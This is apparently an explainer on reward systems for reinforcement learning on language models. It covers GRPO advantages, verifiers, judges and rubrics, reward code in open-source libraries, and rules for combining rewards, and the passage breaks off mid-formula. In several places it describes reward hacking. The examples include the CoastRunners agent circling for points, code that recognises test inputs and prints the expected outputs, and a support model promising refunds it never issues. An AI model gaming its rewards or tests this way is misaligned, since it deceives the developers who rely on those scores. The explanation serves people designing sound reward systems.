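# Flexible reward systems for reinforcement learning on language models

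## What a reward function is, and what makes a reward system flexible

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring what it did, and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers apply it to language models in post-training, the phase after a model has learned to predict text from a large corpus. The language model is the *policy*, a rule that takes the text so far and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) or action, such as a web search. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task, from the prompt to the final answer or last action. A *reward function* is the code or model that assigns a number to a rollout, and training aims to increase that number. Developers usually package a task's prompts, the tools the policy may use and the scoring code together as an *environment*.

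The running example is a company that wants a single model to solve maths problems, complete coding tasks and chat with customers who need support. No single scoring rule fits all of this. Each maths problem has a known answer and each coding task comes with tests, but a support chat has neither, and the company wants it to include correct statements about refunds, solve the customer's problem and keep a civil tone.

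### The training loop

The loop starts with a prompt, say a maths problem. The policy samples several rollouts for it, called a *group*. The rollouts differ because the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities. The reward function scores each rollout, and the trainer converts the scores into advantages, which determine how the model's weights change. Then the loop repeats with new prompts and a slightly different policy.

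An *advantage* measures how much better a rollout scored than its comparison group. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from the Chinese company DeepSeek that many later systems adopted or modified, the advantage of rollout *i* in a group of *G* is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of that rollout. Suppose the policy attempts the maths problem four times and earns rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5, so the rewards lie +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5 away from it. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance, which is also 0.5, and dividing gives advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, define the standard deviation this way. Some software divides the squared distances by *G* − 1 instead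 of *G*, and the same group then yields ±0.87. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on GRPO's update rule, names this convention as one influence on the estimate, along with group size and the diversity of the rewards.

The update raises the probability of the tokens in a rollout with a positive advantage and lowers it for a rollout with a negative one. Leaving out some safeguards, the contribution of one rollout to the gradient is

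$$A_i \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ the token at position $t$, and $\pi_\theta$ the policy with weights $\theta$. The same $A_i$ multiplies every token. If a rollout reasons correctly for two pages and slips in the last line, the update makes all of it less likely. The safeguards limit the size of each step: once a token's probability has moved past a set ratio from its value at sampling time, the objective gives no incentive to move it further in that direction, and an optional penalty holds the policy near an earlier version of itself.

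Because the formula compares rollouts only within their group, a group in which all four rollouts succeed, or all four fail, contributes nothing. A success counts for more when it is rarer in its group. For example, rewards of 1, 0, 0, 0 give the successful rollout +1.73 and the others −0.58 each. Setting the reward for a right answer to 100 instead of 1 changes none of this, since the division removes the scale. Removing the scale is convenient with one reward but causes trouble when several rewards share the formula.

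Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, ran the loop for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 outputs per question, or about 5.3 million scored attempts. Their model's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, although the reward checked only the final answer and the layout of the response, not the reasoning. People could not score millions of attempts during a run, so the scoring has to be automatic.

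### Where the reward comes from

A *verifier* is a program that checks a rollout against a rule, a test suite or a known answer. For maths, Guo and colleagues required the policy to put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, where a program could compare it with the correct one. For competition programming, they ran the code against predefined test cases. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, recommends making a task verifiable wherever possible, because a program returns the same score every time, uses almost no compute, and lets engineers work out what behaviour it encourages. Although verifiers are precise, Shen and colleagues point out that a policy can exploit loopholes in the format rules or test cases to pass without solving the problem.

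For tasks that no program can check, developers can use a *reward model*, a neural network trained on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the better one. They usually assume that the probability of preferring response *a* to response *b* equals $\sigma(R(a) - R(b))$, where $R$ is the network's score and $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the labels. Guo and colleagues trained their helpfulness model on 66,000 such preference pairs. To label the pairs, they had another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judge each one four times with the order of the two responses randomised. They kept only pairs with a clear gap between the two responses.

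An *LLM judge* needs no such special training. It is a general language model that reads the response and scores it as its prompt directs. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report on an open model, describes a judge that scores search tasks by matching the entities in an answer, such as people or places.

A *rubric* is a list of written criteria, usually applied by an LLM judge. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains models to answer research questions with search tools, gives every question its own weighted criteria, and a judge scores each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1. The company in the running example could score support chats the same way, with a weight of 0.5 on correct statements about refunds, 0.3 on solving the problem and 0.2 on tone. A reply that is correct about refunds, half solves the problem and stays polite would earn 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.85.

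Papers disagree somewhat on how far developers can trust such scores. *DR Tulu* credits concrete criteria with reducing the judge's bias and making its scores more consistent. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes models that learn to add self-correction and re-checking without getting better answers, because rubrics reward visible effort. Both can be true, since a precise criterion helps a judge score consistently but may still measure the wrong thing. Shen and colleagues consider trained reward models the easiest to exploit, since long training drives the policy towards unusual outputs on which the reward model's scores mean little. They add that judges can favour wordy or flattering answers. Guo and colleagues did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen policies exploit them in large runs.

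### Why the result must be one number

Whatever the source, its output has to be reduced to a single number before the update, because each token's term in the gradient above has one multiplier, which raises or lowers that token's probability. Suppose one support reply is accurate but curt and another is warm but wrong. Scores of (1, 0) and (0, 1) for accuracy and tone do not determine which reply should become more likely. Someone has to decide how much accuracy matters relative to tone and set the weights accordingly. Shen and colleagues regard this as a structural limit of scalar rewards. Developers must tune the weights by hand, and the parts of the sum may push the policy in opposite directions.

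A reward need not cover a whole rollout. Some methods score individual reasoning steps, so different tokens receive different advantages. Others normalise each reward separately before adding the results. In both cases, each token still ends up with a single advantage.

Turning an assessment into a reward can lose information. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* argues that a single score for the response hides which step failed and which type of criterion it failed on. Sometimes developers discard detail on purpose. The judge for research reports in *Step 3.5 Flash* rates each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied. The middle verdict often disagreed with expert preferences, so the developers mapped the three verdicts onto two values, and they report clearer learning signals and faster convergence as a result.

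### Composing, routing and swapping

Earlier systems mostly used one reward for all tasks. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became the standard method for training chat assistants around 2022, annotators compared pairs of responses and developers trained a reward model on the comparisons. They then froze that model and used its score for every prompt, from arithmetic problems to requests for poems. Changing what the reward favoured generally meant collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model. Guo and colleagues cite the resources this retraining requires as a further reason to use rules on reasoning tasks.

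A flexible reward system lets engineers compose, route and swap rewards without rewriting the trainer. Composing means combining *reward components*, each of which scores a single property, into a *composite reward*. Guo and colleagues summed an accuracy reward and a format reward with equal weight. When their model began to mix Chinese and English in its reasoning, they added a third component, the share of words in the target language. This made the reasoning more readable but slightly reduced performance, a tradeoff they accepted.

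The influence of each part of a composite reward depends on its weight and its range of scores. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a language model to predict how an agent's environment will respond. An LLM judge scores each prediction from 1 to 5 on five criteria, and the average is multiplied by five to give a score between 5 and 25. Some of the data also has a verifier, which returns 0 or 1, and the developers rescale this to 0 or 25 to match the judge's range. They then combine the judge and verifier scores at a ratio of 9:1. If the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, passing the verifier adds 2.5 points, about as much as a half-point rise in the judge's average. The developers describe the verifier as an objective anchor that mitigates reward hacking, but at that weight a modest gain in the judge's score can outweigh it.

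*Routing* means choosing which reward function scores a rollout, usually from a task label in the data. *AgentOmnia* (2026), which trains models to act as agents across many applications, uses each rollout's metadata to route it to rule-based checks, rubric scoring or both. Both methods give a score of 0 or 1. Guo and colleagues sorted general prompts into a safety set and a helpfulness set, each with its own reward model. In the running example, a label on each prompt would send maths problems to an answer checker, coding tasks to a test runner and support chats to the rubric.

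Swapping means replacing one reward while the rest of training stays fixed. The company could try a stricter rubric for support chats and leave the prompts, the sampling and the other two rewards unchanged. Engineers can also change the reward partway through a run. In the last stage of training DeepSeek-R1, Guo and colleagues used preference-based rewards only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because they found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

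These operations are possible because the reward enters the update only through the advantage. Shen and colleagues note that systems which combine rewards change the number entering the formula, but not the formula itself or the limits on step size. Conversely, *OR Else* keeps GRPO's advantages and replaces the loss. This separation also means that a trainer will accept almost any number as a reward. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation of a widely used open-source trainer, includes a sample reward function that returns the length of the response in tokens. Training on it would favour longer responses, regardless of their content.

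### Misspecification and reward hacking

A reward for length would be an obvious case of *reward misspecification*, a mismatch between what the reward function rewards and what its designers want. *Reward hacking* occurs when the policy raises its reward by exploiting such a mismatch instead of doing the task.

The best-known illustration comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which researchers trained an agent to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Players score points by hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that the score would reflect progress towards finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire and crashed into other boats, it scored on average 20% higher than human players without having to finish the race. DeepMind (2020)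 describes the points for targets as a shaping reward, one given for progress along the way, and observes that they changed the optimal policy from racing to circling.

The score was misspecified before training began, and the circling was the hack. A misspecified reward leads to no hack if the policy never finds the flaw. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) formalizes misspecification by treating the reward as an ideal reward plus a term that rewards some unwanted behaviour. Training uses only the sum, and designers cannot subtract the unwanted term because in practice they do not have the ideal reward to compare against. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, links the problem to compressing rich human aims into a scalar score or a pass-or-fail check, which every reward source has to do.

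If the company rewards its model for code that passes tests, a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs also earns the reward. If a judge scores long apologies too highly, the model is rewarded for writing them. Each component, weight and task label can introduce a difference between the reward and what the company wants, although a fault in one small component is probably easier to find and replace than a fault in a single large reward model. Training on all three tasks updates the same model weights, so a habit rewarded in the support chats could also appear in the maths and the code.

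## Connecting reward functions to training: interfaces and routing by task

The company in the running example has an answer checker for maths, a test runner for code and a rubric for support chats, and now has to connect them to a trainer. Five open-source libraries show the main ways to do this. TRL (from Hugging Face) and verl (whose source files carry a ByteDance copyright notice) are training libraries that run the updates and call scoring functions supplied by the engineer. OpenEnv (from Meta's PyTorch project), NeMo Gym (from NVIDIA) and Verifiers (from Prime Intellect) are libraries for building environments, and the engineer writes the scoring code as part of the environment.

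Verifiers and OpenEnv have both used a class named `Rubric` for the code that computes a score. A `Rubric` object may or may not contain a list of written criteria.

| Library | What the engineer writes | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| TRL | `reward_func(prompts, completions, **kwargs)` | A list with one number or `None` per rollout |
| verl | `compute_score(data_source, solution_str, ground_truth, extra_info)` | A number, or a dictionary containing `score` |
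| Verifiers, version 1 | A method of a task class, such as `exact_match(self, trace)`, marked `@vf.reward` | A number |
| OpenEnv | `forward(self, action, observation)` in a Rubric object | A number |
| NeMo Gym | `verify(self, session_id, response, ground_truth)` in a server | A reward |

### How each library produces the reward

TRL has the smallest interface. The engineer gives the trainer a list of reward functions, and the trainer calls each one with a batch of prompts and their completions. It also passes any other dataset columns, such as `ground_truth`, as arguments of the same name. For each rollout, the trainer ignores functions that returned `None` and adds up the other scores, with weights if the engineer has set them. According to Hugging Face's documentation, the list can also include the name of a trained reward model, which the trainer loads. Each function receives the trainer's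 current state, so a reward can change as training advances.

In verl, the engineer writes a function that scores a single rollout, and a *reward manager* prepares the function's inputs and records its score. In verl's source code, the simplest manager converts the response tokens back into text, looks up the reference answer and the name of the data source, and passes all three to the scoring function with a dictionary of extra fields. It then records the score at the position of the last response token and zeros everywhere else. Ding's *Reward Loop* describes several alternatives, including a manager that penalises overlong responses and one that runs heavy computations in a separate process. When a rollout consists of several separate output sequences, the default managers score only the last one, so scoring the earlier ones requires a custom manager.

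In version 0 of Verifiers, whose interface has recently changed, a Rubric object holds a list of reward functions and a weight for each. A function's arguments specify the data it needs, such as `completion` and `answer`, and the library inspects the signature and passes only those. The documentation distinguishes rollout-level functions, which score one rollout and return one number, from group-level functions, which score a whole group. Group-level functions take lists, with plural argument names such as `completions`, and return one number per rollout. In the documentation's example, a group-level function with a weight of 0.5 gives a bonus of 0.2 to every response that appears only once in its group. A rollout-level function could not do this because it receives only one response.

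Prime Intellect's *Overview* marks version 0 as deprecated and due for removal, but its command for starting a new environment still generates the old form. In version 1, documented in Prime Intellect's *Environments*, the reward is a method of the task class. The method receives a trace, the full record of messages and tool calls, and can compare it with data stored in the task. In the simplest example, the task stores the sum of two numbers and the method checks whether the policy's last reply equals it. The marker `@vf.group_reward` replaces the plural arguments.

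OpenEnv builds rewards from Rubric objects, which can be nested to form a tree. Hugging Face's *Rubrics*, a tutorial on the interface, defines each object by its `forward` method, which takes an `action` (what the policy just did, such as the code it submitted) and an `observation` (what the environment sent back, such as the number of tests passed). For the company's coding tasks, the top object could be a weighted sum with one child for tests and another for style. The library includes ready-made parent objects for sums, thresholds and ordered checks.

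Some rewards can be computed only at the end of an episode, as in chess. For these, OpenEnv has a Rubric object that stores each action and observation, returns zero by default until the episode ends, and then computes a final score. It can also reward each step by discounting that score, so that earlier steps get less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a win worth 1 after four steps gives those steps 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1.

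In NeMo Gym, a resources server holds the tools, the state of each rollout and the `verify` function. NVIDIA's *Resources Server* gives pseudocode in which `verify` reads the final state of the session, compares it with the expected outcome and returns 1 or 0. The function can also call an LLM judge. Each rollout has its own session identifier, which keeps parallel rollouts from changing one another's state.

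### Reward code in the trainer or in the environment

In TRL and verl, the reward code normally runs alongside the trainer and scores a finished response using the dataset's information about the prompt. This is enough for the company's maths problems, since the checker needs only the answer. It is less suitable for agents. For example, if the support model can issue refunds through a tool, the reward code should check the database that the tool changes, because the model could promise a refund in its reply without issuing one. That database is part of the environment. A `verify` function in NeMo Gym can inspect it after the last turn, while a function in the trainer would need some way to access it.

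Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation* requires rewards to be computed inside the environment, not in external code. It cites a design document, RFC 004, for the rationale behind this "rewards inside the environment" invariant and the composable interface. The tutorial lists three problems with earlier practice. Each author invented their own form of reward function, so reusing a component meant copying code. Rewards with several criteria became tangled conditions and hand-written averages, with no consistent way to find out which criterion had lowered a score. Without a standard unit of scoring, a framework could not run slow checks in parallel.

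These are mainly arguments for a shared interface, which a trainer can also provide. TRL's list of reward functions already allows composition and parallel scoring. The stronger reasons for putting rewards in the environment are that the environment holds the state to be scored, and that anyone who installs it gets the tasks and reward together.

Engineers can combine the two designs. To train on an OpenEnv environment with TRL, an engineer writes a small wrapper that stores the environment's reward after each step, and a reward function in the trainer reads the stored value. TRL then handles it like any other reward. In the wrapper that Hugging Face describes, each step's reward overwrites the previous one, so a team that wants rewards for intermediate steps has to collect them itself.

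Where engineers keep the reward code does not determine where it runs. Kolavi, Tunstall and colleagues (2026), in *The ultimate guide to RL environments*, built the same environment in six frameworks, including OpenEnv, NeMo Gym and Verifiers. These three all package rewards with the environment. The guide classifies OpenEnv and NeMo Gym as servers, which run separately and communicate with the trainer over a network, and Verifiers as in-process, meaning that the environment runs inside the training program. Packaging mostly affects reuse and versioning, while security depends more on where the code runs.

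A reward function in TRL or verl is ordinary Python, so another project can reuse it if that project's dataset provides the same fields. An environment package is easier to reuse because it includes the data, tools and scoring. In version 1, Prime Intellect separates the *taskset* (the data, tools and scoring) from the *harness*, the program through which the model works on the task. The company could then train its model on the same coding tasks in two different coding agents with the same reward. A Rubric object can also score a fixed dataset outside training, and Hugging Face recommends using the same object for rewards and evaluation. This saves work and keeps the two consistent, but any mistake in the reward will also be in the evaluation.

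**Versioning.** When the reward code is kept with the trainer, its history is part of the training repository. verl can import a custom function from a file path in the configuration, so reproducing a run requires the right version of that file as well as the configuration. An environment package can have its own version number, which helps two teams check that they trained on the same reward, but two runs can use the same package with different reward settings. In version 1 of Verifiers, engineers can change the judge model from the command line or a configuration file, and a pre-release described in Prime Intellect's *Verifiers* let them set the weight of a single reward there. OpenEnv's Rubric objects can partly address this by saving their thresholds and judge prompts alongside model checkpoints, but only if the rubric's author specifies what to save. If the judge is a hosted model, its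 provider may also update it without any change in the company's files.

**Security.** Coding tasks require running programs that the policy wrote. Kolavi and colleagues warn that a crash in an in-process environment can take down the training worker, and that the environment's dependencies must be compatible with the trainer's. A server in its own container avoids both problems. An in-process environment can get similar protection by running risky code in a sandbox (an isolated machine or container), but then the engineer has to manage the sandboxes. Isolation matters more for environments downloaded from a public hub, because someone else's code running in the trainer's process has whatever access the trainer has. A separate server protects the trainer, but by itself it does not protect the tests from the policy's programs if both run in the same container.

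**Debugging.** Trainer-side functions are the easiest to try out. Hugging Face tests its examples by calling them on two short completions and checking the rewards they return. Servers have more parts to get working. When Kolavi and colleagues had the AI model Claude write a Wordle environment in all six frameworks, it finished the in-process versions in minutes, but the server versions needed further rounds to fix their containers and deployment settings. Once a server works, though, engineers can restart or test it without touching the trainer.

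Kolavi and colleagues recommend servers for tasks that execute code, use a shell or browse the web, and in-process environments for games, maths and text reasoning. Following that advice, the company would check maths answers in the training process and run its coding tests on a server. The support chats could run in the training process if the model only talks, or on a server if it also issues refunds.

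### Routing by task

With three tasks in one run, something has to select the reward for each rollout. In verl, the selection depends on a label in the data. An engineer preparing the dataset stores a `data_source` value with every prompt, as verl's *Implement Reward Function for Dataset* describes, and the reward manager passes this value to the scoring function. For the company, the function could look like this:

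```python
scorers = {
    "math":    check_answer,       # compare with the reference answer
    "code":    run_tests,          # run the program in a sandbox
    "support": judge_with_rubric,  # score each criterion with an LLM judge
}

async def compute_score(data_source, solution_str, ground_truth, extra_info):
    scorer = scorers[data_source]  # an unknown label stops with an error
    return await scorer(solution_str, ground_truth, extra_info)
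```

The trainer calls `compute_score` for every rollout and needs no information about the three tasks. To add a fourth, the company writes one more scorer and adds a line to the table. Swapping a reward means changing one line. The reference answer can be a number for maths, a set of tests for code, or the company's refund rules for support.

A dataset's name does not always determine how to score its contents. One maths dataset might contain both numerical problems, which a program can check, and proofs, which need a judge. For such datasets, verl lets engineers read the routing label from another field, and the scoring function can also use the extra fields to choose between checks. VeRL-Omni's *Reward Interface* applies the same mechanism to generated images, using a dataset identifier to determine how to score them.

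In TRL, the trainer calls every reward function on every batch, and each function selects the rollouts it scores, so there is no central table. The company's maths function would check a `task` column, score the maths rollouts and return `None` for the rest. This makes it easy to add a reward that applies to several tasks, such as a length penalty, because the function returns a number for all of them. But the routing rule is spread over several functions, and the labels in each must match the data exactly. In Hugging Face's example, the dataset uses the label "code" while the function checks for "coding", so the function would return `None` for every coding prompt.

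OpenEnv selects rewards inside the tree: a parent Rubric object holds a dictionary of children and chooses one based on a field of the observation. In Hugging Face's example, the parent uses a game identifier to choose between the children for Pong and Breakout. The parent must choose explicitly because the dictionary does not add up its children's scores and raises an error if called directly.

Version 1 of Verifiers needs no such lookup because each task object has its own reward method. The company would define separate task classes for maths, coding and support. Similarly, NeMo Gym scores each rollout with the `verify` function of the resources server that hosts it. These designs remove the risk of a mistyped label, but an engineer still has to assign each prompt to the right class or server.

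### Scoring with slow judges and sandboxes

Comparing two numbers takes almost no time, whereas a call to an LLM judge may take seconds and a test suite may take minutes. Kolavi and colleagues give the example of a step with 64 prompts and 8 rollouts each, or 512 rollouts. If a judge needed two seconds per rollout, scoring them one after another would take about 17 minutes. With 64 requests running at once, it would take 16 seconds.

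The libraries do this with *asynchronous* functions, which let the program do other work while they wait for a judge or sandbox to respond. The simplest manager in verl's source code scores rollouts one at a time, so a single slow check holds up all training unless the engineer sets a time limit. According to Ding, the current default divides each batch among several workers, and each worker scores its rollouts concurrently. Engineers can write ordinary or asynchronous scoring functions, and the system detects which kind it has. If a judge's provider limits requests, another manager caps how many run at once.

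TRL runs asynchronous reward functions concurrently, so a slow judge and a slow sandbox overlap. But each function receives a whole batch, and its author is responsible for sending the judge requests within that batch concurrently. OpenEnv's weighted sum runs its children concurrently if any of them is asynchronous. Hugging Face also advises running lightweight checks before heavier ones, for example by calling a judge only on code that compiles.

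verl can also score each rollout as soon as it ends, which Ding calls streaming. Rollouts vary widely in length, so a trainer that waits for the longest one leaves finished rollouts unscored in the meantime. Streaming needs no special hardware for rule-based rewards. A reward model, however, shares its processors with the policy by default, so it can't start until all rollouts finish. Giving the reward model its own processors lets scoring overlap with generation, but requires extra hardware.

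A *router* distributes requests among the reward model servers. It also gives the scoring function a single address for all of them, so the company could add servers for its support judge without changing `compute_score`.

Group-level rewards limit streaming. According to the reference for Verifiers version 0, a Rubric object can score a single rollout only if it contains no group-level functions. A group-level reward, such as a bonus for unusual answers, therefore can't be computed until the slowest rollout in the group has finished.

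### Logging each component

The trainer needs only one number per rollout, but engineers also need the score on each criterion to see why a reply earned its reward. The support rubric weights accuracy at 0.5, solving the problem at 0.3 and tone at 0.2. A reply that is accurate, half solves the problem and is rude scores 0.5 + 0.15 + 0 = 0.65. A reply that is half accurate, fully solves the problem and has a middling tone scores 0.25 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.65. The policy receives the same reward for both.

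TRL automatically logs the mean and standard deviation of each reward function and of the total reward. It also reports the share of rollouts whose group had no variation in reward, so the policy learned nothing from them. Engineers can log other metrics from inside a reward function. A rubric inside a single function appears in these logs as one reward, so the company would either log its three criteria explicitly or write a separate function for each.

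In verl, a scoring function reports its components by returning a dictionary. For a support chat, it might return a `score` of 0.65 and separate entries for accuracy, solution and tone. The manager uses `score` for training and appends every value to a list under its name. If a batch contains several tasks and only support chats return a `tone` entry, the list for tone is shorter than the batch and its positions no longer match the rollouts. Returning the same entries for every task, with a marker for those that do not apply, avoids this problem. Similarly, TRL requires all processes in distributed training to log the same set of names.

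Verifiers can also track quantities that do not affect the reward. In version 0, these are functions with a weight of zero, and in version 1, the engineer marks them with `@vf.metric`. The company could record the length of its support replies without rewarding or penalizing length. According to Prime Intellect's *Environment Hub*, the trace in version 1 also stores errors and a record of each call to a model, including its settings, token use and timing. An engineer can use the trace to tell a bad answer from a failed request.

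Each Rubric object in OpenEnv's tree stores its latest score, and the `named_rubrics()` method lists all the objects by name, so the same logging code works for a single check or a deep tree. Hugging Face's example creates the environment in the same program as the logging code. If the environment instead runs on a remote server, the client receives the total reward in each step's result. A team that also wants the component scores would probably have to log them on the server or add them to the observation.

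### The claimed benefits and the evidence for them

Most claims about the benefits of these designs come from the organisations that build or maintain them. Hugging Face says that OpenEnv's interface provides composition, inspection and parallel scoring with no extra work for the author. Ding describes verl's system as efficient, flexible and easy to use. Prime Intellect says that separating tasksets from harnesses makes it easy to run arbitrary tasks. NVIDIA says that NeMo Gym's separate servers keep model deployment apart from agent logic and move heavy processing out of the training loop.

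The documented features make some of these claims plausible even without measurements. For example, code that runs judge calls concurrently will usually finish sooner than code that runs them in sequence. NVIDIA reports that it trained its Nemotron 3 Super model with 21 NeMo Gym verifiers and 37 datasets, generating about 1.2 million rollouts. This shows that modular rewards can work at that scale, but without a comparison run it does not show how much effort they saved or whether they improved the model.

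The comparison by Kolavi and colleagues comes closest to an outside test, but it is not fully independent because they work at Hugging Face, which maintains TRL and hosts OpenEnv's documentation. The scaling benchmark they cite is also in a repository belonging to one of them. The benchmark measured how many environments could run at once with at least 95% of requests succeeding. A server with 8 processor cores handled 2,048, whether or not it ran in a container. Two machines with 96 cores between them handled 128 at first, then 16,384 after the testers corrected the settings of the load balancer, the program that distributes requests. Kolavi and colleagues conclude that the server is rarely the bottleneck and that starting sandboxes and running tools takes most of the time.

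These figures measure capacity, not whether composable rewards reduce mistakes or help engineers find a faulty component faster. A fair test of that would compare teams doing the same work with and without composable rewards. On reuse, Kolavi and colleagues found that the same environment could work in all six frameworks and that the choice of framework mainly affects convenience. But they had to write the environment six times, because the frameworks share no standard protocol. A reward component may be easy to reuse within one library and still need rewriting for another.

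## Combining several rewards into one score

For coding tasks, a company may want programs that compile, pass their tests and are easy to read. Engineers have to choose a rule for combining the scores for these three qualities, and two rules applied to the same scores can rank the programs differently.

### Weighted sums

The most common rule multiplies each component's score $s_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds the results:

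$$R = \sum_i w_i s_i$$

Hugging Face's coding example for OpenEnv adds a test score, weighted 0.7, to a style score, weighted 0.3. The test score is the share of tests that pass. The style score is 0.6 if the code contains two blank lines in a row and 1 otherwise. This is only a toy check, and it would penalize code that follows Python's official style guide, which asks for two blank lines between top-level functions. A program that passes every test but has a style score of 0.6 scores 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88 overall. A program that compiles, passes no tests and has perfect style scores 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.3.

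A weighted sum trades off its components at a fixed rate. Here, better style can add at most 0.12, as much as passing about 17% of the tests. That may be a sensible trade between two nearly correct programs, but it makes no sense for a program that does nothing useful. The right rate can also differ between prompts. In *The Perfect Blend*, Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024) give the example of a reward that is 90% helpfulness and 10% harmlessness, which may work well for safe prompts but lead to risky answers to dangerous ones.

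The floor of 0.3, which also appears in real environments, does no harm if every program in a group receives it, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean. Problems start when style scores vary within a group that fails. Suppose four programs fail every test, two with a style score of 1 and two with a score of 0.6. Their rewards are 0.3, 0.3, 0.18 and 0.18, which GRPO turns into advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1 after dividing by the standard deviation. The policy then learns only about blank lines, from advantages as large as those produced by two right and two wrong answers to a maths problem.

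### Gates, sequences and conditions

A gate returns zero when a score is below a threshold $\tau$. In OpenEnv, it otherwise passes the score through unchanged:

$$\text{gate}_\tau(s) = \begin{cases} s & \text{if } s \ge \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A fail-fast sequence evaluates components in order and returns zero as soon as one of them returns zero, without running the rest. If they all pass, Hugging Face's example implies that the sequence returns the last score:

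$$R = \begin{cases} s_n & \text{if } s_1, \dots, s_{n-1} \text{ are all nonzero} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The coding example applies a compile gate, then the weighted sum. Code that does not compile gets 0, whatever its style. The gate does not remove the 0.3 floor, because a program can compile and still fail every test. A longer version of the example adds a second gate that requires at least half of the tests to pass.

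A gentler option is to *condition* one reward on another. The company could keep the credit for tests and count style only when at least half of them pass:

$$R = 0.7\,t + 0.3\,s \cdot \mathbf{1}[t \ge 0.5]$$

where $t$ is the test score, $s$ is the style score, and the last factor is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. The three rules give the following rewards to programs that compile:

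| Program | Weighted sum | Gate on tests, then weighted sum | Style conditioned on tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tests pass, style 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 5 of 10 tests pass, style 1 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 4 of 10 tests pass, style 1 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.28 |
| No tests pass, style 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

The gate removes the floor, but it also removes partial credit below the threshold. If a group of four programs with perfect style pass 0, 1, 2 and 4 of 10 tests, the gate scores them all 0 and the policy learns nothing from them. The conditioned rule scores them 0, 0.07, 0.14 and 0.28, which gives advantages of about −1.18, −0.51, +0.17 and +1.52, so the policy moves towards the program that passes the most tests. Early in training, when few programs pass half of their tests, this difference could determine whether the policy learns the task at all.

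A gate is suitable only if everything below the threshold is equally worthless and the check behind it is accurate. One unreliable test can lower a program from 5 passes to 4, which reduces its score by 0.07 under the weighted sum, 0.37 under conditioning, and 0.65 behind the gate. With conditioning, the second component has almost no influence if the condition almost never holds, and a program that passes the tests by cheating also collects the style reward. Engineers often make a bonus for short answers conditional on correctness, because otherwise the policy could earn it with short wrong answers.

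A gate's effect depends on its position as well as its threshold. In another of Hugging Face's examples, the compile gate is one term of a weighted sum, with weights of 0.2 for compiling, 0.5 for tests and 0.3 for style. The gate can zero only its own term, so code that does not compile can still earn 0.3 for style. A similar mistake can occur in a sequence, which stops only when a score is exactly zero. A program with a test score of 0.1 continues through the sequence unless a gate first changes that score to 0.

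### Penalties and masks

A penalty subtracts a cost when a rollout does something undesirable:

$$R = s - \lambda p$$

where $p$ measures the unwanted behaviour and $\lambda$ sets its price. Suppose the company penalises support replies that promise a refund its rules do not allow. If such a promise raises the rest of the score by 0.3, a penalty of 0.2 still leaves the reply better off, whereas a penalty of 0.5 does not. Engineers therefore need to know the most that a violation could gain, and that amount may grow as the policy improves. A penalty that is too large can also make the policy avoid everything near the violation, such as any mention of refunds.

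For GRPO, subtracting 0.5 for a bad promise is equivalent to adding 0.5 for its absence, because the two versions differ by a constant that cancels within the group. They are not equivalent in a fail-fast sequence, where a program that does not compile scores 0. If penalties can reduce the score of a program that compiles to −0.2, it scores lower than one that does not compile. Engineers can avoid this by ensuring that rollouts that pass the early checks never score below zero.

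*Masking* removes a rollout from the loss instead of giving it a score. In the gradient, each rollout's term is multiplied by a mask $m_i$ of 0 or 1:

$$\sum_i m_i A_i \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})$$

Leaving a sample out of training is useful when its score would be meaningless, for example because a sandbox crashed. Suppose three programs in a group of four earn rewards of 1, 1 and 0, and the sandbox crashes on the fourth. Scoring the crash as 0 gives the fourth program an advantage of −1, even though its code may have been correct. If the trainer instead leaves that program out of the loss and the group's statistics, the other three have advantages of +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41, and the fourth has no effect.

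Masking is appropriate only if the policy's behaviour did not cause the failure. If a program times out because the policy wrote an infinite loop, masking removes the negative advantage that the sample should have received. Training then discourages infinite loops less than wrong answers.

### A sum that acts like a logical AND

Gates suit tests and compilers, which have obvious thresholds. Scores from reward models have no obvious threshold, and a weighted sum lets a high score on one property offset a low score on another. Suppose one reward model scores accuracy and another scores politeness. With equal weights, replies scoring (3, −3) and (0, 0) both total 0, although the first is probably rude enough to upset a customer.

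Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, proposed transforming each score before adding:

$$u(x, y) = \sum_i \log \sigma\big(r_i(x, y) - r_i^{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

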